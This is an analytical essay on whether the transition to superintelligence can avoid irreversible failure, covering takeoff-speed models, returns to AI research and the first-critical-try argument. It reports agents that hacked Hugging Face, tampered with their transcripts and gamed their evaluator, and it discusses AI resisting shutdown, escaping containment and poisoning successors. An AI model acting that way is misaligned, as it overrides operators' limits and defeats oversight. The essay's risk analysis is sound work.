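# Can the first superintelligent AI get through its early period without catastrophe?

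## What the transition is, and what counts as a catastrophic early failure

Superintelligence means an AI system, or a group of them, that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The transition to it starts when AI matches human experts at AI research and ends when superintelligence is established. An early failure is a serious error, by the AI or by the people who build and oversee it, during the transition or soon after. People could survive many such errors and learn from them. The errors that matter most are the irreversible ones, after which humanity permanently loses the ability to correct course.

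### The basic terms

Superintelligence is a much higher threshold than the one most forecasts use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A superintelligence has to be far more capable than the best humans. It need not be a single machine. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, told CBS News that a massive cluster of AIs smarter than all of humanity together would certainly count (*Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*).

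Small changes in wording shift the forecasts by decades. In the expert survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task is 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, is 2116.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or humanity intend, and a system that does not is misaligned. Those intentions can differ, so a system could faithfully serve its developers and harm everyone else. Good behaviour in a test does not prove that a system is aligned, because it can behave well for reasons that stop applying after the test.

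Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. It comes in degrees. AI already writes most of the code at the companies that develop it, while people set the direction. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes the "full" version as a model going on to build its own successor with no human intervention. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants legal speed limits on that version.

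An intelligence explosion might follow. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

### Good's argument and Bostrom's three speeds

The argument for expecting such an abrupt change goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided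 it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The paper nonetheless opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Good says little about the hardest step in his argument. A machine could design a better one without the improvement being large or the next round being quick. If each new idea is much harder to find than the last, the series slows down and may stop. Good's proviso about docility also assumes a solution to most of what researchers now call alignment.

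The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence a "takeoff" and classifies takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. A slow takeoff gives societies time to adapt. In a fast one, they can rely only on preparations already in place, and Bostrom writes that "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost". In a moderate takeoff, people would probably see what was happening, but setting up a treaty or a new regulator can easily take longer than the takeoff itself.

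*Superintelligence 6*, a commentary on this part of the book, gives the relation behind the classification:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Progress speeds up whenever the effort grows faster than the difficulty, which becomes more plausible once the system supplies much of the effort itself.

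Other writers use the same words for different lengths of time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months, and slow if it takes years or decades. A six-month takeoff is therefore fast on their scale but moderate on Bostrom's. An intelligence explosion, as Chan and colleagues define it, could also be moderate on Bostrom's scale, so it need not be as sudden as the name suggests.

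### Where early failures come from

An AI may want the wrong thing, in the sense that training has left it steering towards outcomes its developers did not intend. Chan and colleagues point to a case from 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI had assigned to separate cybersecurity tests coordinated with one another, hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The agents also tried to manipulate the system that assessed their performance, which looks more like chasing a good result by any available route than carrying out a grand plan. This is still misalignment, because OpenAI only wanted to measure what the agents could do.

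An AI may also mean well and get things wrong. No superintelligence exists yet, so the nearest evidence is ordinary incompetence in current systems. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6, an OpenAI model, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced human researchers can complete, and bad motives aren't needed to explain those failures. If a much more capable and perfectly loyal successor missed a similar fault while training the next model, it would pass the fault on, and a test for bad intentions would find nothing. OpenAI's leadership has conceded that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", in a company post quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

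People could also cause a catastrophe by misusing an AI that has no defects. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. A faction that had automated key state functions would need fewer willing humans to seize power. CBS News quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that even companies that succeeded in controlling their systems would have created "the most intense concentration of power in human history". Some critics regard misuse as the only real danger. Common Dreams quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who denies that superintelligence is coming and says the risk comes from the people who control the software.

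Mismanagement is less dramatic than misuse and easier to document. The Hugging Face break-in is a case of mismanagement as well as misalignment, because the agents got internet access that OpenAI had not authorised. In November 2026, Anthropic said publicly that it had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, La Nación reported. The count doesn't show how serious each one was, but it suggests that a leading developer still had a lot of ordinary security work to do at that date.

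Solving alignment completely would still leave the risks of honest error and misuse. This counts against a view that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, describes as common and argues against. On that view, everything depends on alignment, because humanity permanently loses its power over events if alignment fails, and the AI solves the remaining problems if it succeeds. Someone who holds this view could reply that an aligned superintelligence would spot its own likely mistakes and warn against bad uses of itself. That may be true, but the reply works only if the system becomes good at this before its first serious mistake and the people in charge listen.

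### Catastrophic and irreversible

A failure is catastrophic when it harms whole societies, through mass death, the collapse of systems that large populations depend on, or the loss of people's say over their own future. Whether a failure is irreversible depends on what people can still do afterwards. If they can find out what happened, stop the system responsible and try something else, the failure is recoverable, however terrible it was.

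The Hugging Face break-in was easily recoverable. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei thinks it did little tangible damage, but that more capable systems behaving the same way could disrupt digital infrastructure and leave behind persistent botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

A failure can do enormous harm without counting as catastrophic in this sense. If an AI-run cyberattack cut off a continent's electricity for a month, many people would die, but the survivors could repair the grid, trace the cause and ban the system that did it. A failure that does much less immediate harm might be worse. Chan and colleagues describe misaligned systems that "poison" the development of their successors, and others that keep running outside their operators' infrastructure in networks that people struggle to contain. Neither has to hurt anyone at first,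 but both take away people's means of putting things right, so nobody can stop the harms that follow.

Most accidents are different, because a wrecked reactor does not resist being repaired. A capable misaligned system would have a reason to resist being shut down, since that would stop it from pursuing its goals. If it can out-think its overseers, their second attempt to stop it may go worse than their first. The overseers may also have become less capable in the meantime. Chan and colleagues note that as people drop out of AI research, they could lose the expertise needed to find and fix problems. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials who might one day refuse an order. If those people were replaced by automated systems that might never refuse, a human seizure of power could similarly become permanent.

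Some arithmetic shows why this changes the judgement. The costs of recoverable accidents add up, and each accident can make the next less likely. An irreversible error ends the series, so the chances of avoiding one have to be multiplied together. If a transition consists of n risky steps, and each carries an independent probability p of irreversible error, then

chance of getting through = (1 − p)ⁿ

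If each of 50 steps carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all of them safely is about 60%. A risk that seems tolerable at each step therefore becomes a risk of about 40% overall.

Those numbers are invented, and the assumption of fixed, independent odds is doubtful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to picturing AI as a throw of dice with a set probability of disaster, arguing that developers and governments change the odds through their choices. That seems right, and it fits the formula, where the result improves if people lower p or take fewer risky steps. But p is hard to estimate, because engineers usually learn failure rates from failures, and nobody can collect statistics on irreversible ones. This is why so much depends on the first critical try, the first time anyone deploys a system that could defeat humanity if it were misaligned.

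The test is harder to apply at the time than in hindsight. On the day a group of agents escapes onto the internet, people may not be able to tell whether it is a nuisance they will clear up in a month or the start of something permanent. A catastrophe may also happen gradually, with no single day when it began. People could hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, in steps that are each easy to undo when taken, until they can no longer reverse the overall result.

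### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that humanity's actions over the next year would greatly affect the world it ends up in. According to the extracts in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he thinks models no longer lack the intelligence to greatly surpass people in every field, and that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation". He found it hard to imagine people keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, and he rejected a "handover" of society to AI. His competitors made similar statements that month. Amodei called the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey", and Anthropic delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks.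 On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. All of these men sell the technology they describe, which is a reason for some caution about their claims. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, pointed out that Wang did not offer to slow Meta down or ask the government to step in.

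Wang was reacting to a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released it on 20 November after working on it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof had passed its formal check the day before Wang wrote, though some reports on his post still described it as unverified. The volunteers and experts behind Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem was the right one, and several separate checkers accepted the argument, which runs to 17 million lines of code. In December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that no journal had published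 a complete human-readable account, and that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard had noted that nobody yet fully understands the proof.

The result is strong evidence of what AI can do in mathematics, but weaker evidence of what it can do elsewhere. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, though Claude often outpaced him after that. More importantly, people can trust a proof they do not understand because a mechanical checker can verify it, and no such checker exists for a new drug, a law or a plan for training the next model. Chan and colleagues allow that AI could become superhuman in narrow domains such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it does so generally, which would give society more time. Elon Musk's claim in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* therefore goes further than the proof supports. The proof does not justify confidence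 that the matter can wait, either. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News in September that current systems were "nowhere near" general human capabilities, a view that has become difficult to maintain, at least in mathematics.

### The questions, in order

Judging whether the transition can go safely involves six questions. Their order matters because the answer to each affects how hard the later ones are.

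1. How fast would capability grow once AI does most of the work of AI research? This sets the time available for everything else.
2. What has to work on the first attempt, and what can people still learn by trial and error?
3. Which mistakes might a new superintelligence make even if it means well?
4. Do the abilities that protect people arrive before the ones that endanger them?
5. When something does go wrong, how long do humans have to notice it and stop it?
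6. Given those answers, should developers or governments pause, and if so, when and for how long?

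## Estimating how fast capability would grow

Once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, each improvement gives the developer more and better automated researchers, but further improvements become harder to find. Bostrom describes the balance between these effects as the ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance. Economists have modeled it mathematically and tried to estimate the parameters. Their results lean towards accelerating progress, but are uncertain enough that progress could slow down instead.

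### The feedback loop

A company begins by running many copies of its best model as researchers. The copies find, for example, a better training method or a way to run the model with fewer calculations. The company uses the discovery to run more copies on the same chips, or to train a more capable model with the same computing power ("compute"). It then uses the improved system to look for the next discovery.

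None of this requires new hardware. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can redeploy an improved model almost at once, whereas better chips require factories that take years to build. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, also treats the software loop as the classic case. Feedback already exists in chip design, where better chips have long helped engineers design better ones, but AI would replace the engineers as well as improve their tools.

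From the start, the automated workforce could be far larger than the thousands of people that frontier companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by that figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

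The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's systems, but the first ones may cost more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) raises the possibility that early systems would have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people until efficiency improved.

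Forethought also has a toy model of how the same loop can speed up or slow down. It starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before (2, then 6, then 18), the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows because the workforce only doubles each time. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 8 months. The threshold is a factor of two, at which every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential.

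### The basic growth equation

Let A stand for the AI's capability and dA/dt for the rate at which it grows. The usual model is

dA/dt = kA^r

where k sets the overall pace and the exponent r sets how strongly existing capability feeds further growth. If r is 0 there is no feedback, and capability rises in a straight line. If r is ½, capability grows roughly as the square of time. Any value between 0 and 1 gives growth that is faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential, so each doubling takes longer than the last. At exactly 1 the solution is the familiar exponential, with a constant doubling time.

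Above 1, the doublings get shorter and the curve goes to infinity on a particular date. Take r = 2, with A starting at 1 and k equal to 1 per year. The solution is

A(t) = 1/(1 − t)

If capability first doubles after six months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, capability becomes infinite at the end of the year. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

Hardly anyone who uses these models expects infinite capability. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats a singularity as marking the date by which a model must have stopped fitting reality. The model could still be accurate before then, and its later failure is little reassurance if it holds through a millionfold gain in capability. So it matters whether growth that outpaces every exponential has to lead to a singularity.

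### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation above it does have to, because every r greater than 1 produces a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of raising A to a power. Suppose instead that dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. Climbing a small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ all the way to infinity is

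t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If this total is finite there is a singularity at t*. For f(A) = A^r, it is finite whenever r is above 1.

If f(A) = A log A, the proportional growth rate is f(A)/A = log A, which rises with A, so growth eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which increases without limit, so A stays finite at every date. If L = log A, then dL/dt = (dA/dt)/A = log A = L, so L grows exponentially and A grows as the exponential of an exponential.

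Such an equation could arise if A counts researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to log A, because everyone benefits slightly from everyone else's results. Ord concedes that this is a narrow case. His more important argument is that each cycle of a real feedback loop takes time. A company has to train a model, test it and put it to work before the model can contribute to its successor. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time.

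If every generation takes at least a week, only a finite number can fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite, however large the improvements are. Capability could reach infinity by a fixed date only if infinitely many generations came before it, so generation times would have to approach zero quickly enough for their sum to be finite. Times of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on shrink quickly enough, because they add up to 1, but times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit.

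Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when the generation times have a finite sum and the gains in capability have an infinite one. Two of his examples show that the generation times can matter far more than the size of the gains. If the nth generation takes a time of 1/n and multiplies capability by the enormous factor 2^A, there is never a singularity, because the times have an infinite sum. But a singularity does occur if the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to capability.

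Some numbers help here. Suppose each generation doubles capability and the first takes three months. A thousandfold gain needs ten doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024. With a fixed generation time that takes 30 months. If each generation is 20% shorter than the last, it takes

3 × (1 − 0.8^10)/(1 − 0.8) ≈ 13.4 months

and even an infinite number of generations would fit into 15 months. The last column of the table shows what happens if generations shrink by 20% each time until they reach a month and then can't get any shorter.

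| Gain in capability | Fixed at 3 months | 20% shorter each time | 20% shorter, down to 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold | 30 months | 13.4 months | 15.1 months |
| Millionfold | 60 months | 14.8 months | 25.1 months |
| Billionfold | 90 months | 15.0 months | 35.1 months |

The one-month floor removes the singularity but delays the first thousandfold gain by less than two months. Ord's theorem therefore rules out the most extreme growth curves without much slowing the early part of the transition, when people would have to keep control. Ord warns that research running at ten times its present speed would deliver a decade of progress every year, even if the shape of the curve did not change.

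He thinks generation time probably has a floor. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around a model. But those tools are a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, and the gains would soon run out if nobody changed the model itself. On his account, growth would be faster than exponential while generation times were falling, exponential once they reached the floor, and slower still as capability approached some ceiling.

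### Returns to research effort

Nobody can measure r directly before AI takes over the research. Economists estimate a related quantity, the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times AI software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. Chan and colleagues also call this quantity r, and it has the same threshold of 1, so it is easy to mistake for Ord's exponent.

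Both come from the same equation:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much progress rises when labour rises, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E is proportional to A, and the right-hand side becomes a constant times A^(1 + λ − β). Ord's exponent is therefore 1 + λ − β, while the returns to research effort are λ/β.

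The returns and the exponent are both above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so an estimate of the returns shows whether progress would accelerate. It doesn't show how sharply, because the same returns are compatible with different exponents. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the returns are 1.4 and the exponent is 1.2, so each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before. With λ = 2.8 and β = 2, the returns are still 1.4 but the exponent is 1.8, so each doubling takes only 57% as long as the one before.

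Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and values above 1 imply accelerating growth. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of them extend well below 1.

From these data Chan and colleagues calculate how long the pace of progress would take to rise tenfold after full automation. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of A then raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. A tenfold increase in pace needs about 8.5 doublings. Training efficiency currently doubles about every 4.5 months through software improvements alone. If the first doubling takes that long, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, a year's progress at today's pace would take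 about five weeks.

The result depends on full automation, on returns staying at their historical level, and on neither compute nor data limiting progress. It may be too conservative in starting from today's rate of progress, since the arrival of millions of automated researchers should itself raise that rate sharply. Forethought guesses that efficiency would then double every month or two. If the first doubling took one month, the same nine doublings would take about four months.

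In another respect, the smooth equation seems to predict growth that is too fast. The ninth doubling in the series takes about two weeks, so a company whose training runs still lasted three months would need nearly four doublings from the last run. That could happen if each generation brought enormous gains, but the equation doesn't show that such gains are needed. Including generation time, as Ord does, makes this requirement explicit.

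The value of λ is also suspicious. In the economic theory that Ord describes, λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way. An average of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Compute was growing rapidly over the same years, so the estimates may credit researchers with some of what the extra chips did, which would fit a bias that Chan and colleagues acknowledge. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, the returns would be almost exactly 1. A lower λ would probably come with a different β, so this only shows how easily the margin above 1 could disappear. Most estimates also have biases in the other direction, because they leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run and treat a brilliant researcher as equal to some number of mediocre ones.

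### What could slow the loop down

Diminishing returns are the best-documented reason that growth in capability might slow. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, a steady rate of progress has taken more and more researchers, as Chan and colleagues note. AI software may have high enough returns (above 1) to escape this, but the estimates Forethought collected vary widely: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation problem), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Allowing for improvements that these figures miss, Forethought guesses that returns are now between 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 if the stock of chips stops growing. The lower range gives little reason to expect returns above 1 rather than below it.

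Software progress could be fast even if it fizzled. If returns were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, each later doubling would take about 35% longer than the one before, yet software would still improve about thirtyfold within a year. Returns must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Forethought sees no reason for those limits to lie just above human level, since humans are probably just the first species clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible one.

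Compute is a more serious constraint, because researchers need chips to run experiments. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is not possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Some historical evidence suggests they do. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at large scale but fairly small ones at small scale, so a company limited to small experiments might have missed its value. Each increase in compute may also have made new discoveries easy to find, and this would stop if compute stopped growing.

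On the other hand, developers can often predict how a large model will behave from much smaller ones. Forethought gives the example of GPT-4, some of whose properties OpenAI predicted from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Tireless automated researchers could also catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop a failing one early. Forethought adds that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. But greater efficiency also makes the frontier models bigger, and Chan and colleagues point out that the company gains nothing from this reduction if useful experiments have to keep up with the frontier. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they do, and I think that is the most valuable thing outsiders could learn.

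A shortage of data would probably make progress uneven before slowing it overall. According to Chan and colleagues, internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for a system more capable than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers have got round this by letting models attempt problems and learn from automatic checks of the answers. AI research has many such checks, since an agent can change a training method and see whether the resulting model improves. In biology, most feedback comes from laboratory experiments, which give slower and noisier results. Ord argues that even unlimited computing efficiency might not produce a system that excels at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. An AI could therefore improve quickly at building AI while remaining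 mediocre at other tasks, perhaps including judging whether its successor is safe.

*A few tasks that only people can do* could slow down everything else. If AI made 90% of the work instantaneous and people still had to do the remaining 10% at their old speed, research would go at most ten times faster. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Fifteen distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones. The Riemann Hypothesis proof is partly consistent with this, since a mathematician steered Claude towards the approach that worked.

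The human share does not have to stay fixed, though. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result, covering both hardware and software, in which sufficiently fast automation can produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They also cite evidence that models are sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed, the skill that the interviewees thought would be hard. Neither finding shows how much work will be left for people or for how long, and there are no good data on either question.

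Training time also limits how fast capability can grow. The largest runs last three months or more, and a faster researcher still has to wait for them to finish. Developers can reduce the delay by improving a model after its main training run, or by using efficiency gains to shorten the next one. In Forethought's example, a company uses a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency to make a run three times shorter while giving the model ten times as much effective training. Developers would also have more reason to hurry, because a model that took months to train would be out of date when it was finished. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Chan and colleagues are less sure, since nobody has direct evidence of how far these methods can go. Ord is also sceptical about very short generations, which is a reason not to rely on the methods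 indefinitely.

### Does a fast takeoff assume too much?

Luuk (2026) makes a more general argument about slow tests in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. A fast takeoff requires a superintelligence to make discoveries much faster than people do, and the discoveries must also take little time in absolute terms. Luuk thinks that meeting either requirement makes the other harder to meet.

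In his model, intelligence is the ability to choose which hypothesis to test. An agent with skill q picks the best available hypothesis with probability q and otherwise picks at random. If a share p of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of picking a productive one is q + (1 − q)p. A superintelligence with q = 0.9 therefore has an advantage over an ordinary researcher with q = 0.1 of

(0.9 + 0.1p)/(0.1 + 0.9p)

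When every hypothesis is productive, p and the ratio are both 1, so intelligence gives no advantage. As productive hypotheses become rarer, the ratio rises towards 9, the ratio of the two skills, but never exceeds it.

Luuk simulated this on artificial problems. With no dead ends added, the superintelligence finished 1.8 times faster than the ordinary researcher. With three dead ends for every real hypothesis, it finished 7.5 times faster. The advantage grew because the ordinary researcher got stuck, while the superintelligence's own time barely changed, from 12 steps to 13. So if genius gives a big advantage in a field, that field is full of dead ends, and in the physical world it takes slow experiments to find out which ideas are dead ends. When Luuk made each test take 100 times longer, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed about 900 units of time instead of about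 9.

I don't think this is a strong argument against a software-driven explosion. Luuk accepts that tests in purely digital fields can be quick even with many dead ends, and most AI research is digital. The ceiling of 9 follows from the skill levels he chose. His model also fixes the duration of each test, but a better scientist might design an experiment that settles several questions at once. The argument is stronger against stories in which a new superintelligence invents nanotechnology within days. It applies to AI research to the extent that the only reliable test of an idea is a training run lasting months, so its strength there depends on the same unknown facts about compute and training time.

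### Forecasts and expert opinion

Davidson and Houlden (2025) give the most explicit forecast of the size of an explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. Their model combines the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to research effort, the diminishing value of extra researchers working in parallel, and the distance to the limits of software. In a summary for Forethought, they estimate about a 60% chance that software alone compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, which include the contribution of growing compute.

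To illustrate the larger gains, Davidson and Houlden cite a guess by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that a millionfold improvement in software might turn 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million superintelligent ones thinking at 120 times human speed. Davidson and Houlden describe their own model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers. In an online discussion of the paper, one of them conceded that the estimate of the limits to software was especially speculative and that a wider range would be reasonable, which would make very dramatic explosions more probable. It seems fair to treat the 60% as only a considered opinion that an explosion of moderate size is more likely than not.

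The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, models both when automation arrives and the takeoff that follows. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then was lower. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), new evidence moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the timelines slightly more. These dates are for the start of takeoff, and a takeoff that starts in 2028 could still be slow.

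Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world very suddenly, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one that transforms it somewhat less suddenly. Many developers are competing, so each has a reason to use a system as soon as it works. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles over a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be unprecedented in economic history.

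His argument is persuasive about capability inside the leading companies, where progress comes in many small steps, but less so about what outsiders would see. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep their research-capable models for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. If the half who expected internal use are right, progress that looks smooth to a developer could look like a jump to a government that sees only the released products.

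Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Most of those at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while the academics were more divided and several saw major obstacles. Twenty of the 25 ranked automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 16 interviews the researcher expressed some scepticism about explosive growth on technical grounds, and compute came up as a constraint in 11. Only two researchers clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. One company researcher objected to the "all or nothing" picture of it and expected gradual, observable change.

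It is hard to know which camp to trust. A former company researcher told the interviewers that people in the labs had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Others pointed out that believers choose to work in the labs, and that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate. The sample was small and far from random, since Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 agreed. The interviews also predate the advances of 2026, which have weakened some of the academics' doubts about what language models can do, but not their doubts about compute.

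### What current measurements show

Automation has gone furthest in writing code. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Writing code is only part of research, so Anthropic's figure for its research and development as a whole is more informative. The share that AI completed autonomously, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

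Anthropic has nonetheless found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. The two findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, a project would take 74% of its former time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. AI would have to do half the work to double the pace. At 75% the speed-up would be 4 times, and at 90% it would be 10 times. These figures treat a share of the work as a share of the time, and ignore the help that AI gives people with the rest. A company could therefore go from a modest acceleration to a dramatic one while automating its research at a constant rate.

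Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation are not yet large enough for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. They also cite the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they take a human expert. That length has doubled about every three months since 2024, and if the trend continued, AI could complete projects that take an expert several months by mid-2028.

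Ord cautions against relying too heavily on this measure because METR's tasks take humans at most 16 hours, and even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability at the kinds of task in the test. The AI might still be poor at learning on the job or having original ideas. There is also no agreed unit of intelligence. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the standard Elo rating scale, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether AI progress is "faster than exponential" can depend on a similar choice of scale.

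Even a perfect measure would not show how capability will grow in the future. Suppose capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after that. In the standard model, this pattern would mean a singularity was coming. But if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless one assumes the shape of the curve in advance. He suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, which would be much easier to measure than returns to research effort because a company knows when it began training a model and when that model started work on the next one.

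## Deciding what has to work on the first attempt

People usually make a technology safe by letting it fail and then fixing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that this can't work for superintelligence, because the first serious failure would kill everyone who might have learned from it. Many of their critics accept that there will be a first try that has to work. The two sides disagree mostly about how much people could learn beforehand, and how many separate things would then have to go right at once.

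### The before-and-after argument

Yudkowsky published a long version of the argument in 2022, and he and Soares simplified it for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It has three premises:

1. Developers have to align an AI before it could win a conflict with humanity.
2. The alignment then has to carry over to conditions in which nobody has tested it.
3. If it doesn't carry over, nobody gets to repair it.

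Developers train an AI system by letting it act, scoring the result and adjusting the system. As Yudkowsky pointed out, they can't do this with actions that would kill them, so all the training has to happen while the system is too weak to do lasting harm.

An AI's situation changes once it becomes powerful. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of someone who is thinking of making their colleague Bob the dictator of their country. They could first try him out as mock dictator of a town, but the townspeople could still beat him up, so his good behavior there would reveal little about what he would do with an army. An AI in a laboratory is like Bob in the town, because it has no realistic way to kill everyone. A superintelligence would have a way and would know it. If it also preferred to keep its goals, it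 could stop people from changing them.

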